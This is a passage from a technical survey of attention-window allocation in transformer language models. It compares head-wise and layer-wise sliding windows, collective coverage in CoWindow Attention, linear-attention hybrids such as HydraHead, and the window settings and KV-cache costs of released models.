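so the layer uses 15/16 of the memory and computation of a uniform window. The same doubling across four groups of layers, from the bottom of the network to the top, also uses 15/16 of the uniform budget. Applying both multiplies the two fractions, which gives about 88%. With a base of 128 tokens, the windows are:

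| Layers | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Second quarter | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Third quarter | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Top quarter | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

Every head in a layer can read the nearest tokens, and fewer and fewer heads can read tokens further back. This suits ordinary text, where most predictions depend on the tokens just before them.

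The researchers trained 12-layer models with eight heads per layer from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on the characters of enwik8.

| Attention | Average window | WikiText-103, perplexity | enwik8, bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform window | 128 | 30.70 | 1.22 |
| Uneven heads | 120 | 29.96 | 1.16 |
| Uneven layers | 120 | 30.19 | 1.16 |
| Uneven heads and layers | 112.5 | 29.56 | 1.11 |
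| Full attention, 1,024-token inputs | – | 28.61 | 1.12 |
| Full attention, 2,048-token inputs | – | 28.33 | 1.10 |

On WikiText-103, the combined design closed about half the gap between the uniform window and full attention, with a smaller budget than the uniform window. Uneven heads helped more than uneven layers, as in the MoA and ConSA experiments, but the difference was small. The advantage over a uniform window held for every base from 64 to 512 tokens. With a base of 256, the uneven model reached 28.92, better than the 29.20 of a uniform window of 512, which uses more than twice the budget.

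The order of the layers also mattered. Reversing it, with long windows at the bottom and short ones at the top, raised perplexity from 29.56 to 30.46, which is worse than varying the windows only across heads. Models that learn their own spans in training also ended up with short ones in the bottom layers. Windows that grew in equal steps (64, 96, 128 and 160) instead of doubling gave a perplexity of 29.90, though their total was also slightly smaller.

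These experiments all used short text. The longest window was 512 tokens with a base of 128 and 2,048 with a base of 512, and the full-attention models also read at most 2,048 tokens. On a longer document, no head could attend to the first page, and this would barely affect perplexity. The results show that uneven windows make better use of nearby context, but not whether they help a model find a distant fact.

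Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with each kind of window, on about 260 million tokens. The base window was a quarter of the input length. On eight common-sense tests with three worked examples in the prompt, the uneven model averaged 49.0 and the uniform one 47.1, and each scored higher on four. With five examples, the averages were 49.9 and 42.7. The comparison did not include a full-attention model, so it does not show how much either window lowered the scores.

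### One band of distances per head

Even if heads have different windows, none of them can read the oldest text when the longest window is too short. Another family of designs makes every earlier token visible to at least one head in a layer.

*Making Every Head Count* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives each head its own band of distances. With 1,024 tokens and eight heads, one head attends to the current token and the 127 before it, the next head attends to the 128 before those, and so on back to the start. Together, the eight heads compute as many attention scores as one head with full attention. Training ran about twice as fast, not eight times, because the rest of the model needs as much computation as before and managing the bands adds overhead.

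The evidence on quality is weak. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 35.3 over six multiple-choice scores with the method and 34.0 with full attention, but guessing would average about 33. In the ablation on a smaller model, the method scored 34.3 and a sliding window scored 33.8. The method had scored 36.8 at the same model size in the main comparison, so differences this small mean little.

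The lowest-scoring variant in that ablation, at 32.9, removed what the researchers call local sharing. This is odd because the published formula gives the heads no shared tokens. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoWindow Attention* that the released code does include a shared local window, so the better results probably came from a mixed design in which all heads read the recent text and divide the rest among themselves.

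### How CoWindow Attention divides the text

CoWindow Attention, from September 2026, makes that mixed design explicit. For each new token, it assigns the earlier text to the heads as follows:

1. Every head can read the first few tokens, which serve as attention sinks.
2. Every head can also read a window of recent tokens.
3. The software cuts the text between these two parts into equal slices, one for each KV head.
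4. Each KV head can read its own slice as well as the shared tokens. Query heads that share a KV head share its slice.
5. Each query head applies the softmax to the tokens it can read, and the layer combines the outputs of all heads as usual.

With *N* tokens, *H* KV heads, *s* sink tokens and *r* recent tokens, the number of tokens that each head can read is

$$s + r + \frac{N - s - r}{H}$$

In the main experiments, every head can read one sink token and the 1,023 most recent tokens. For an input of 8,192 tokens, the other 7,168 are divided equally among eight KV heads, so each head gets a slice of 896 older tokens. Each head can therefore read 1,920 tokens, or 23% of the input. The nearest slice runs from 1,023 to 1,918 tokens back, and the farthest from 7,295 to 8,190. Together, the eight heads can read the whole input, which Shi and colleagues call collective coverage.

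With full attention, one retrieval head can search the whole input for a name. When heads cover the input collectively, each can search only the recent text and its own slice, so the model needs a retrieval head in each of the eight groups. Most of these heads will find no match in their slice, but they can put their attention weight on the shared sink token without harm. A model trained with the slices can develop the extra heads. If a designer imposed the slices on a finished model, each existing retrieval head would probably lose access to seven eighths of the older text.

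### The same window size, different coverage

To separate the effect of window size from that of coverage, Shi and colleagues trained small models on a recall task. Each sequence begins with 256 random key-value pairs, and the model must later give the value for a given key. Because the pairs are random, the model has to read them in the input.

The researchers kept the number of tokens per head the same and varied how many different slices the eight KV heads read. With one slice, all eight heads read the one next to the recent window. With two slices, four heads read each one, and with four slices, two heads read each one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three input lengths. A model with only the recent window and a model with full attention serve as reference points.

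| Different slices | Older text covered | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, recent window only | 0% | 17.48 | 14.12 | 5.34 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 53.53 | 32.99 | 21.32 |
| 2 | 25% | 62.74 | 40.37 | 32.92 |
| 4 | 50% | 83.91 | 61.75 | 52.32 |
| 8 (CoWindow Attention) | 100% | 100 | 100 | 89.73 |
| Full attention | 100% | 100 | 100 | 89.97 |

The row with one slice is an ordinary uniform window because the slice joins directly onto the recent tokens. At 8,192 tokens, every head attends to the last 1,919 tokens and the first token. At the same budget, recall rises from 21% with this uniform window to 90% with collective coverage.

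In this experiment all heads have windows of equal size, and the harm from uniform windows almost disappears once the heads stop attending to the same tokens. The harm came from leaving part of the text outside every head's window. The usual explanation is instead that heads need windows of different sizes, so a single size wastes memory on local heads and gives global heads too little context. The heads still differ in how far back they attend, so the result does not justify giving every head the same span.

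The task is especially favourable to this conclusion because the pairs are at the start of the sequence, and the layouts with one, two or four slices leave out the oldest text. Those layouts would have been at less of a disadvantage on a task that depended on the middle of the input. On ordinary Wikipedia text, Multi-Scale Window Attention improved on a uniform window without covering the older text at all, so window sizes also matter when the useful text is close by.

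Coverage also beat methods that select tokens by their content. With the same number of tokens per query, DeepSeek's sparse attention (DSA), which picks individual tokens, reached 53.7% at 8,192 tokens, and MoBA, which picks blocks, reached 50.1%. These methods can attend to any part of the text, but they must first predict which parts will matter.

### Results at 14 and 32 billion parameters

Shi and colleagues then trained 14-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 296 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens and another 36 billion in sequences of 32,768. In a separate experiment, they continued training 32-billion-parameter models for 64 billion tokens. In a 32,768-token sequence, each head in CoWindow Attention could read 4,992 tokens, or 15% of the input.

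| Model and attention | Knowledge | Reasoning | RULER, 32,000 tokens | RULER, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, full attention | 72.32 | 64.46 | 89.42 | 65.84 |
| 14B, MoBA | 70.58 | 59.71 | 87.17 | 61.52 |
| 14B, DSA | 70.23 | 63.28 | 87.67 | 64.05 |
| 14B, CoWindow | 72.70 | 64.87 | 89.13 | 66.60 |
| 32B, full attention | 75.62 | 75.67 | 92.70 | 82.03 |
| 32B, CoWindow | 76.07 | 75.53 | 92.58 | 81.78 |

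CoWindow Attention stayed within 0.8 points of full attention in every comparison. The two 14-billion-parameter models had the same perplexity after the first stage of training and differed by less than 0.01 after the second. These results are much stronger evidence than the recall task, because the models are large and RULER includes retrieval from inputs far longer than any head's window.

The averages don't show how results differ between tasks. For the last column, the researchers used YaRN, which stretches a model's position encoding to inputs longer than those in training. At that length, the 14-billion-parameter CoWindow model scored 13.2 on finding the most common words in a long list, while full attention scored 5.8. On a test with several questions about planted facts, CoWindow scored 84.6 and full attention scored 88.3. Without the common-words task, CoWindow's small lead on RULER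 would become a small deficit. The researchers repeated each evaluation five times but used only one random seed for training at this size, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could reverse in another run.

### Fewer reads, the same cache

CoWindow Attention reduces computation but not the size of the KV cache, because it defines the slices by distance from the current token, and that distance changes as the text grows. For example, the token at position 1,000 is in the first KV head's slice when the text is 2,048 tokens long, in the seventh's at 8,192 tokens, and in the eighth's at 131,072. The seventh head doesn't attend to the token for thousands of steps and then does, so the token's keys and values for that head have to stay in memory.

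*S2-Attention* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a design rule. A head can drop a stored token only if no later step will read it again, so older text should be divided among heads by its fixed position in the document, not by its distance from the current token. In the paper's design, every head reads the most recent blocks of text and every *s*-th older block, with different heads starting from different blocks. If *s* is 8, one head keeps blocks 1, 9, 17 and so on, and another keeps blocks 2, 10, 18 and so on. Each head then stores about an eighth of the older text, and together the heads cover all of it.

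Their 7-billion-parameter model matched full attention on benchmark tasks and found every needle in needle-in-a-haystack tests with 128,000-token inputs. However, one layer in six kept full attention, and those layers could have done the retrieval on their own. The experiment therefore supports combining windowed and full-attention layers, but it does not show how much the windows' coverage contributed.

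In the earlier example of a 32-layer model with eight KV heads per layer, the cache for 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB with either CoWindow Attention or full attention. But with CoWindow Attention, each head reads only 17,280 of those tokens for each new token, so the chip loads about 2.1 GiB instead of 16. The 7.6-fold memory reduction that Shi and colleagues report for generation refers to the working memory of the attention step, which falls from 64 MiB to 8.4 MiB. They leave it to future work to move unread parts of the cache off the graphics card.

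Computation also still grows quadratically with input length, because each head attends to at least an eighth of the text. When the input doubled from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens, the time for one forward pass through the attention step rose from 5.6 to 21.8 milliseconds, almost four times as much. Full attention took 160 milliseconds at the longer length, so the saving is large. However, it is close to a constant factor set by the number of KV heads, and a model with a single KV head would save nothing.

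In generation at 131,072 tokens, the attention step ran three times faster than full attention. Total training computation for the 14-billion-parameter model fell by 28.5% with sequences of 32,768 tokens, but by only 3.1% with sequences of 4,096.

### Linear attention in place of a window

HydraHead (Tan et al., June 2026) uses linear attention instead of a window in three quarters of its heads and keeps full attention in the rest. These proportions are fixed in advance, but because HydraHead converts a trained model, Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers could use measurements to choose which heads keep full attention.

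The running summary that a linear-attention head keeps is a matrix *S*, which it updates at each token. The version in HydraHead, called Gated DeltaNet, uses

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The bracket erases what the matrix held under the new key, and the next term writes the new value there. The number $\beta_t$ sets the strength of both operations, and $\alpha_t$, which is at most 1, lets older content fade. If both equal 1 and the key has length 1, a query identical to the key returns exactly the value just written. Later tokens with similar keys will partly overwrite it.

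With vectors of length 128, the matrix has 16,384 entries, as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The head thus receives information from the entire text, but in very compressed form, so exact retrieval needs the heads with full attention.

To find those heads, the researchers swapped parts of the model's activity between two prompts:

1. They took a needle test and made a copy with a different answer of the same length.
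2. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded the output of each head.
3. In the run on the original prompt, they replaced one head's output with its output from the copy, while holding the attention outputs of later layers fixed.
4. They measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell, as a fraction of the fall when the whole prompt changes.
5. They repeated the procedure for heads that act on the answer only by feeding other heads.

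Eight prompt pairs for each of five needle tests were enough for a stable ranking. Of the 448 heads, 29 (about 6.5%) were critical for retrieval, close to the 3–6% that Wu and colleagues found in older models with a different method. The critical heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both critical heads and several replaceable ones. The final ranking also gave weight to general ability, measured in the same way.

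### Which heads keep full attention

After replacing the heads, Tan and colleagues retrained the model in three stages on about 2.3 billion tokens. They matched each layer's output and then the model's predictions to those of the original, and finally trained the model on texts of 16,384 tokens. The table compares five ways to choose the quarter of heads with full attention. The needle scores are for a single needle, and the reasoning score is the average of four tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and logic.

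| Heads with full attention | Needle, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Needle, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| Random, equal number per layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| Highest ranked in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| Highest ranked across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

When every layer kept the same number of full-attention heads, choosing those heads by rank or at random made little difference on the longest inputs. Retraining probably allowed the remaining heads to take over the work of the ones that changed. The large gain came from letting the number of full-attention heads vary between layers. In MoA, which never changes the weights, most of the gain came from giving heads within a layer different windows.

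Leaving some layers without full attention hurt performance when fewer heads had it. With one head in eight on full attention, ranking heads across the whole model gave a score of 58.1 on the longest inputs, and requiring at least one such head in every layer raised it to 81.0. With a quarter of the heads on full attention, the requirement made little difference (81.7 and 83.9). This fits evidence from CoWindow Attention that a layer benefits when at least one head can attend to the whole text.

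The two kinds of heads also needed balancing. In the last layer, the linear heads' outputs were up to 6.2 times as large as the other heads'. Removing the step that rescales each head's output lowered the needle score on the shorter inputs from 98.7 to 85.1.

### HydraHead against other hybrids

The researchers trained several other hybrids in the same way. The best layer-wise design used full attention in a quarter of the layers and linear attention in the rest. It scored 89.1 and 85.0 on the two needle ranges and 19.8 on reasoning, while the final version of HydraHead scored 98.5, 87.5 and 31.0. Part of the gap comes from HydraHead's larger cache. Because its query heads share KV heads, its cache is 35% of the full size, compared with 25% for the layer-wise design. But even with full attention in only one head in eight, HydraHead roughly matched the layer-wise design on retrieval and scored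 29.5 on reasoning.

A design that combined a 4,096-token window with linear attention in every layer had the best reasoning score, 47.3, but its needle scores were 20.8 and 3.7. As with the ConSA benchmarks, most of the reasoning prompts fit inside the window. Tan and colleagues suspect that the retraining was also too short for this design to learn to handle long inputs.

After longer training, on 15 billion tokens, HydraHead found a single needle 94.5% of the time at 256,000 tokens. The original Qwen3-1.7B found it 40.2% of the time with YaRN, and without YaRN it failed completely at 128,000 tokens and above. Much of this gain may be unrelated to how the heads are divided, because HydraHead also removes the rotary position encoding from the full-attention heads. In an earlier test, that change and a rescaling of the queries together raised the score on the longest inputs from 3.0 to 40.6.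 At 32,000 tokens, which the original model can handle, the two models were about equal on single needles (99.8 and 99.9).

The conversion also lowered the average score on the four short reasoning tests, from 54.0 for the original to 50.6 for HydraHead. Almost all of the loss was on the mathematics word problems of GSM8K, where the score fell from 69.5 to 52.8. The programming score rose from 43.0 to 47.2.

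The experiments do not include a version with a plain window in the other three quarters of the heads, so they do not show whether linear attention gives better answers there than a window would. The nearest comparison is RTPurbo, which gave its local heads windows of 8,192 tokens. Such a window takes 128 times as much memory per head as HydraHead's matrix, so linear attention has a clear advantage in memory.

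## How released models allocate windows

CoWindow Attention and HydraHead treat heads within a layer differently from one another, but released models usually use the same span for every head in a layer. Most layers have a short window, and roughly one in every four to six has full attention.

### Window sizes and ratios

Google's Gemma 2 (2024) alternated layers with a 4,096-token window and layers with full attention. Gemma 3 (2025) shortened the window to 1,024 tokens and placed five windowed layers before each full-attention layer. In its 4-billion-parameter version, layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 have full attention, and the layers after layer 30 all have windows, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Gemma 4 keeps the five-to-one ratio except in its smallest version, which uses four to one (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Gemma 4 E4B has a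 512-token window in 35 of its 42 layers, according to *AnchorCredit* (2026).

Several developers have shortened their windows to 128 tokens. Xiaomi did so in January 2026 with the 309-billion-parameter model described in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and kept the same window in the successor it published in October, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The models in *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) also have 128-token windows. Some models still have longer windows, including the one in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and Olmo 3, whose settings Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) give in *Cracks in the Foundation*. Poolside's programming model, *Laguna XS.2*, has a window of intermediate length.

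| Model | Date | Window | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 4,096 | None |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 4,096 | Every second layer |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 1,024 | About one in six |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 4,096 | One in four |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | 128 | 9 of 48 |
| Laguna XS.2 | May 2026 | 512 | 10 of 40 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2026 | 512 | 7 of 42 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 128 | One in four |
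| ZGCM-1 | September 2026 | 128 | 5 of 32 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | October 2026 | 2,048 | 13 of 52 |

On long inputs, memory depends almost entirely on the share of layers with full attention, shown in the last column. If one layer in four has full attention and the input has 131,072 tokens, the cache is 27.3% of its full size with a 4,096-token window and 25.1% with a 128-token window. If only one layer in six has full attention, the 128-token window reduces it to 16.7%. Window size matters more on short inputs. At 4,096 tokens, with one layer in four using full attention, a 4,096-token window doesn't shrink the cache, while a 128-token window cuts it by almost three quarters.

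Some developers also vary the number of heads by layer. In Laguna XS.2, each windowed layer has 64 query heads and each full-attention layer has 48, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Every layer has 8 KV heads, so this does not change the cache size. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains the difference as a way to reduce compute in the layers that use the most. On a 131,072-token input, the 48 heads of a full-attention layer make 6.3 million reads for each new token, while the 64 heads of a windowed layer make about 33,000. Xiaomi varied the KV heads instead. MiMo-V2-Flash has eight in each windowed layer and four in each full-attention layer, which halves the cache in the layers that use most of the memory.

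Few models combine windows of different lengths. *NeoMME* (2026), an encoder for text and images, alternates between windows that extend 256 and 1,024 tokens in each direction, but all heads in a layer still use the same length.

DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention that selects earlier tokens by their content instead of their distance. This saves computation, but Apple's *RATTENTION* points out that a model must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens if it may select any of them later.

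### How short the window can be

The same Apple researchers tested how far they could shorten the window when every fourth layer keeps full attention. They trained models of 3 and 12 billion parameters from scratch, with either a plain window or a window plus linear attention in the other layers. The linear part adds each token to a running matrix *S*, but token *t* reads the matrix as it stood before the window began:

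$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^\top v_t, \qquad o_t^{\text{linear}} = \phi(q_t)\,S_{t-w-1}$$

Here $\phi$ is a function based on the softmax. The layer rescales the two outputs and adds them. Both parts use the same queries, keys and values, so the linear part needs no extra attention matrices.

The 3-billion-parameter models trained on 4,096-token inputs and the 12-billion-parameter models on 8,192-token inputs.

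| Attention in three of every four layers | 3B, MMLU | 3B, GSM8K | 12B, MMLU | 12B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 56.7 | 34.2 | 52.4 | 36.7 |
| Window of 4,096 | – | – | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Window of 2,048 | 55.7 | 29.5 | 48.6 | 33.3 |
| Window of 1,024 | 55.7 | 32.9 | – | – |
| Window of 512 | 55.5 | 28.0 | – | – |
| Window of 512 and linear attention | 55.6 | 33.7 | 52.9 | 37.4 |

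A plain window lowered MMLU scores by about one point in the smaller model and by up to four in the larger one. The smaller model's GSM8K scores fall, rise and fall again as the window shrinks, so differences of a few points on that test are probably noise. In the larger model, a 512-token window with linear attention matched full attention. In another set of 12-billion-parameter models, trained on 4,096-token inputs, a 256-token window with linear attention scored 53.8 on MMLU, against 53.0 for full attention, while 64- and 32-token windows scored between 49 and 50.

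The researchers also ran RULER on the 3-billion-parameter models straight after training. At 4,096 tokens, full attention scored 80.4, a plain 2,048-token window scored 73.5, and a 512-token window with linear attention scored 80.8. At 32,000 tokens, full attention and the plain window both scored below 1, while the window with linear attention scored 29.6. None of the models had trained on inputs that long, and developers normally add such training, so the near-zero scores probably exaggerate the gap.

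The savings were smaller than the short windows suggest. A training step for the 12-billion-parameter model on 4,096-token inputs took 2.26 seconds with linear attention, 2.10 with a plain window and 2.21 with full attention. The researchers used the chip's specifications to calculate a speedup in generation of up to 60% over a 4,096-token window, but they did not measure it.

Xiaomi found that a shorter window can even be better. It trained 32-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens in 8,192-token sequences and another 40 billion in 32,768-token sequences, then fine-tuned them. NoLiMa is a needle test in which the question and the needle share few words. MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve one of several similar items from a long conversation.

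| Attention | MMLU | RULER, 32,000 tokens | NoLiMa | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 89.4 | 49.7 | 32.5 |
| Some layers with a 128-token window | 58.3 | 89.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 |
| Some layers with a 512-token window | 58.3 | 84.7 | 38.5 | 19.6 |

Xiaomi suggests that a very short window forces the full-attention layers to learn all the long-range attention, whereas a 512-token window lets the windowed layers do part of it badly. The recurrent models described earlier are consistent with this, since their long-term memory also trained better alongside a short window. But the developers caution that the finding may depend on their settings. The NoLiMa score fell by almost 13 points when the window was made four times as long, which is surprising enough that the result needs to be replicated.

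Both windowed models in the table have a learned sink. Each head has one trained number, *s*, that appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\exp(s) + \sum_{t}\exp(a_{it})}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the head's score for token *j*. A head that finds nothing useful can then give every token a small weight. In the four-token example from the beginning, a window of two tokens changed the last two weights from 0.04 and 0.11 to 0.27 and 0.73. A learned sink with *s* = 4 brings them back to 0.04 and 0.11. Without the sink, Xiaomi's model with a 128-token window scored 54.9 on MMLU, 2.4 points below full attention.

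These short windows work only because other layers attend to the whole context. *INTRA* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with a window in all 32 layers, after some training to adapt. Lengthening the window from 575 to 4,096 tokens raised the needle score at 4,000 tokens from 0.11 to 1.00, but the score at 32,000 tokens rose only from 0 to 0.11.

The same researchers compared two ways to distribute the same total amount of long-range attention across layers. One model kept an eighth of full attention in each of 16 layers and scored 0.13 on retrieval. The other kept half in each of four layers and scored 0.92. Concentrating long spans in a few layers can therefore work much better than spreading them thinly over many. The comparison did not include giving long spans to only a few heads.

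### Windows combined with shared KV heads

The best controlled evidence on how much attention windows hurt long-context performance comes from Bertsch and colleagues, who trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data. They trained each model on 140 billion tokens, then on 10 billion more in 64,000-token sequences. Some models had Olmo 3's pattern of three layers with a 4,096-token window and one with full attention. The researchers then tested the models on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, at 32,000 tokens.

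The windows lowered the HELMET score by 1.1 points in a model without shared KV heads, and by 9 points on average in models with them. A 9-point loss is large, since scores across all 26 models ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Short benchmarks predicted HELMET scores poorly, as the models' average on 16 of them explained only 17% of the variation. Extending the long-context training to 50 billion tokens raised the scores of all three models tested, but left the gaps between them about the same.

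This matters for the released models because nearly all of them combine windows with shared KV heads. Muse Glimmer 30B, for example, has 32 query heads and two KV heads in each layer. But the loss may be smaller in practice because many of these models can discard unwanted attention. MiMo-V2-Flash has a learned sink, and Muse Glimmer, Laguna XS.2 and Motif 3 have gates that can reduce a head's output. Bertsch and colleagues did not test either mechanism, but they found that sinks were associated with better long-context scores, and that models with windows had weaker sinks in their full-attention layers.

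### Fewer and wider heads

When only a few layers can attend to distant tokens, their design matters more. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (October 2026), Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi asked whether those layers should have many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They trained models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, using a 512-token window in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. They varied the length of each head's query, key and value vectors in the full-attention layers, and used fewer heads when the vectors were longer to keep memory and computation the same.

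The scores are averages over 13 RULER tasks and seven input lengths from 4,000 to 262,000 tokens.

| Vector length | Query heads and KV heads per layer, 3B | 0.6B | 3B | 3B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 and 8 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 16 and 4 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 |
| 512 | 8 and 2 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 |

The widest heads scored highest at every length, and the 3-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short tasks (49.7, 48.6 and 50.5). The size of the gain is uncertain because the small models' scores are averages of three training runs, and the 10-point difference between the narrowest and widest heads is less than twice its standard error. The larger models had one run each.

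Longer queries and keys seemed to help more than longer values. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, lengthening only the queries and keys gave 37.8, while lengthening only the values gave 31.3. This suggests that narrow heads have trouble distinguishing the right token from similar ones, which a needle test depends on.

Tokui and colleagues also counted retrieval heads, using Wu and colleagues' score. The small model with narrow heads averaged 7 among the 96 query heads in its full-attention layers, and the one with the widest heads averaged 6.3 among 24. Retrieval heads therefore made up a larger share of the layer when heads were wider. Better-trained attention explains only part of the gain. When the researchers froze the attention matrices during the long-context training, the model with the widest heads still gained 7.4 points, while the one with the narrowest gained nothing. Unfreezing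 the matrices added about two points in each case. The rest of the network apparently adapts better to wide heads.

### Why developers choose windows by layer

Software normally computes all the heads of a layer together, in one operation over one block of memory. A single window shared by all the heads fits this well, and highly optimised code for it already exists. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) adds that fixed windows make the cache size predictable and don't require selecting tokens for each query.

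The cache creates a second obstacle because one long span can determine the memory use of a whole layer, as with the learned spans of 2019. For example, each layer of the earlier 32-layer model has eight KV heads. With an input of 131,072 tokens, if one KV head needs the whole input and the other seven need 512 tokens each, the layer needs about 66 MiB of cached data. A rectangular cache, which stores the same number of tokens for every KV head, takes 512 MiB, the same as full attention. Separate arrays for each KV head would avoid the extra memory use.

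In some models, giving the heads in a layer different windows would not save cache memory. Motif 3 uses a method from DeepSeek that stores one compressed vector per token for the whole layer and expands it into 16 KV heads when needed. The vector has to stay as long as even one head can still read the token, so shortening the windows of the other 15 heads frees no memory. Shorter windows save cache memory in such a model only when they apply to every head in the layer.

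Training on long texts adds a third reason. Motif's developers split 262,144-token sequences across eight graphics processors and chose a different method for each kind of layer:

- **Windowed layers:** Each processor holds 32,768 consecutive tokens and needs only the last 128 tokens of the preceding processor's share. This cuts the keys and values it receives by a factor of 1,024 compared with passing all the shares around.
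- **Full-attention layers:** The processors exchange data so that each one has the entire sequence for ten of the 80 query heads and two of the 16 KV heads. Since every head does the same amount of work, no processor has to wait for a slower one.

Mixing window sizes within a layer would undermine both methods. A windowed layer with one global head would have to move the whole sequence for that head. A full-attention layer with a few windowed heads would leave some of the eight processors idle unless the global heads divided evenly among them.

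Newer kernels, the programs that carry out attention on the chip, have removed part of the problem. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, turns a short rule about which tokens a query may read into a single efficient kernel. The rule can depend on the head, so giving heads different windows takes only a few lines of code. Uneven heads can also run fast, since CoWindow Attention was three times as fast as full attention in generation at 131,072 tokens. But the hardware measurements in Zhao's *Asymmetric Attention Heads* showed no saving from uneven windows, so limiting which tokens each head may read does not guarantee less computation.

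A flexible mask also does not shrink the cache. The kernel can skip tokens that a head may not read, but their keys and values stay in memory until other software deletes them. MoA did shrink the cache, but it allowed only two window rules per layer to keep the software fast. The obstacles to uneven windows are now mostly engineering work on cache management and on training across many processors.

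### Whether a few full-attention layers are enough

Fitting windows to individual heads may not be worth the effort if a few full-attention layers preserve quality. Xiaomi's 32-billion-parameter comparison supports this view, since the model with 128-token windows matched or beat full attention on every long-context test. The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B both have five windowed layers for each full one, but they scored 66.0 and 96.4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. The models differ in many other ways, but Gemma 4's score shows that a model with this ratio can retrieve well.

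The remaining cache can also be small compared with the weights. For a 32,000-token input, Gemma 4 31B's cache takes 1.10 GB when stored in 8-bit numbers, while its weights take 19.2 GB even when compressed. Shrinking the cache further would make little difference to one person using the model on one machine, but it would matter more on a server, where every user has a separate cache.

Head-wise allocation could still save a good deal of memory at longer inputs. ZGCM-1 has 32 layers and 8 KV heads of dimension 128, like the earlier worked example. At 131,072 tokens with 16-bit numbers, its cache takes about 2.5 GiB, against 16 GiB with full attention in every layer. If only 13 of the 256 KV heads had full attention and the rest used the model's 128-token window, the cache would take about 0.8 GiB. Windowed layers therefore already provide most of the possible saving, but the cache could still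 be about three times smaller.

The head-size study suggests that that saving might come from KV heads that no retrieval head uses. The small model with narrow heads had about seven retrieval heads and 24 KV heads in its full-attention layers. Even if each retrieval head used a different KV head, 17 KV heads would serve none of them. Windows on those 17 would cut the cache of the full-attention layers by about 70%, provided that the other heads do not need distant text for anything else. With the widest heads, each layer had a single KV head, so its cache could not be divided by head. If designers move towards fewer, wider heads, the choice between layer-wise and head-wise allocation will matter less.

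Layer-wise designs also delay the movement of information. *Post-Boundary Bridge* distinguishes which text a token can reach from how soon new information can travel. When one layer in four has full attention, information that a token gathers in one of those layers must wait four layers before it can again travel beyond the window in a single step. With one in six, the wait is six layers. A design with a global head in every layer avoids this wait, but the wait need not be harmful. In the induction circuit, for example, a previous-token head can work in a windowed layer and pass its result to an induction head in the next full-attention layer.

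The direct comparisons of head-wise and layer-wise allocation are small. In ConSA, at 1.7 billion parameters, head patterns beat layer patterns, but mostly on inputs that fitted inside the window. HydraHead beat the best layer-wise hybrid at the same size, but it used linear attention instead of windows and had a larger cache. In MoA, at 7 billion parameters, uneven heads had a large advantage, but there was no training, and training might have helped the layer-wise plan.

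Apple's researchers tried a related split in their 3-billion-parameter model, with linear attention in some heads and windowed attention in others. This version scored 36.5 on MMLU, against 42.2 when every head in the windowed layers used both. The result is evidence against that split, but it does not test whether to vary attention by head or by layer. The MMLU gap may be partly due to chance, since full attention scored only 36.8 in the same test and the averages on easier tasks were almost equal (68.1 and 68.2).

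These experiments leave out the design that released models use. A fair test would compare two models of at least several billion parameters, trained from scratch on long texts with the same cache size and learned sinks or gates. One would have full attention in every fourth or sixth layer, and the other would have it in a few KV heads in many layers. Retrieval scores at 128,000 tokens or more would show whether heads with uneven windows preserve anything that a few full-attention layers lose.
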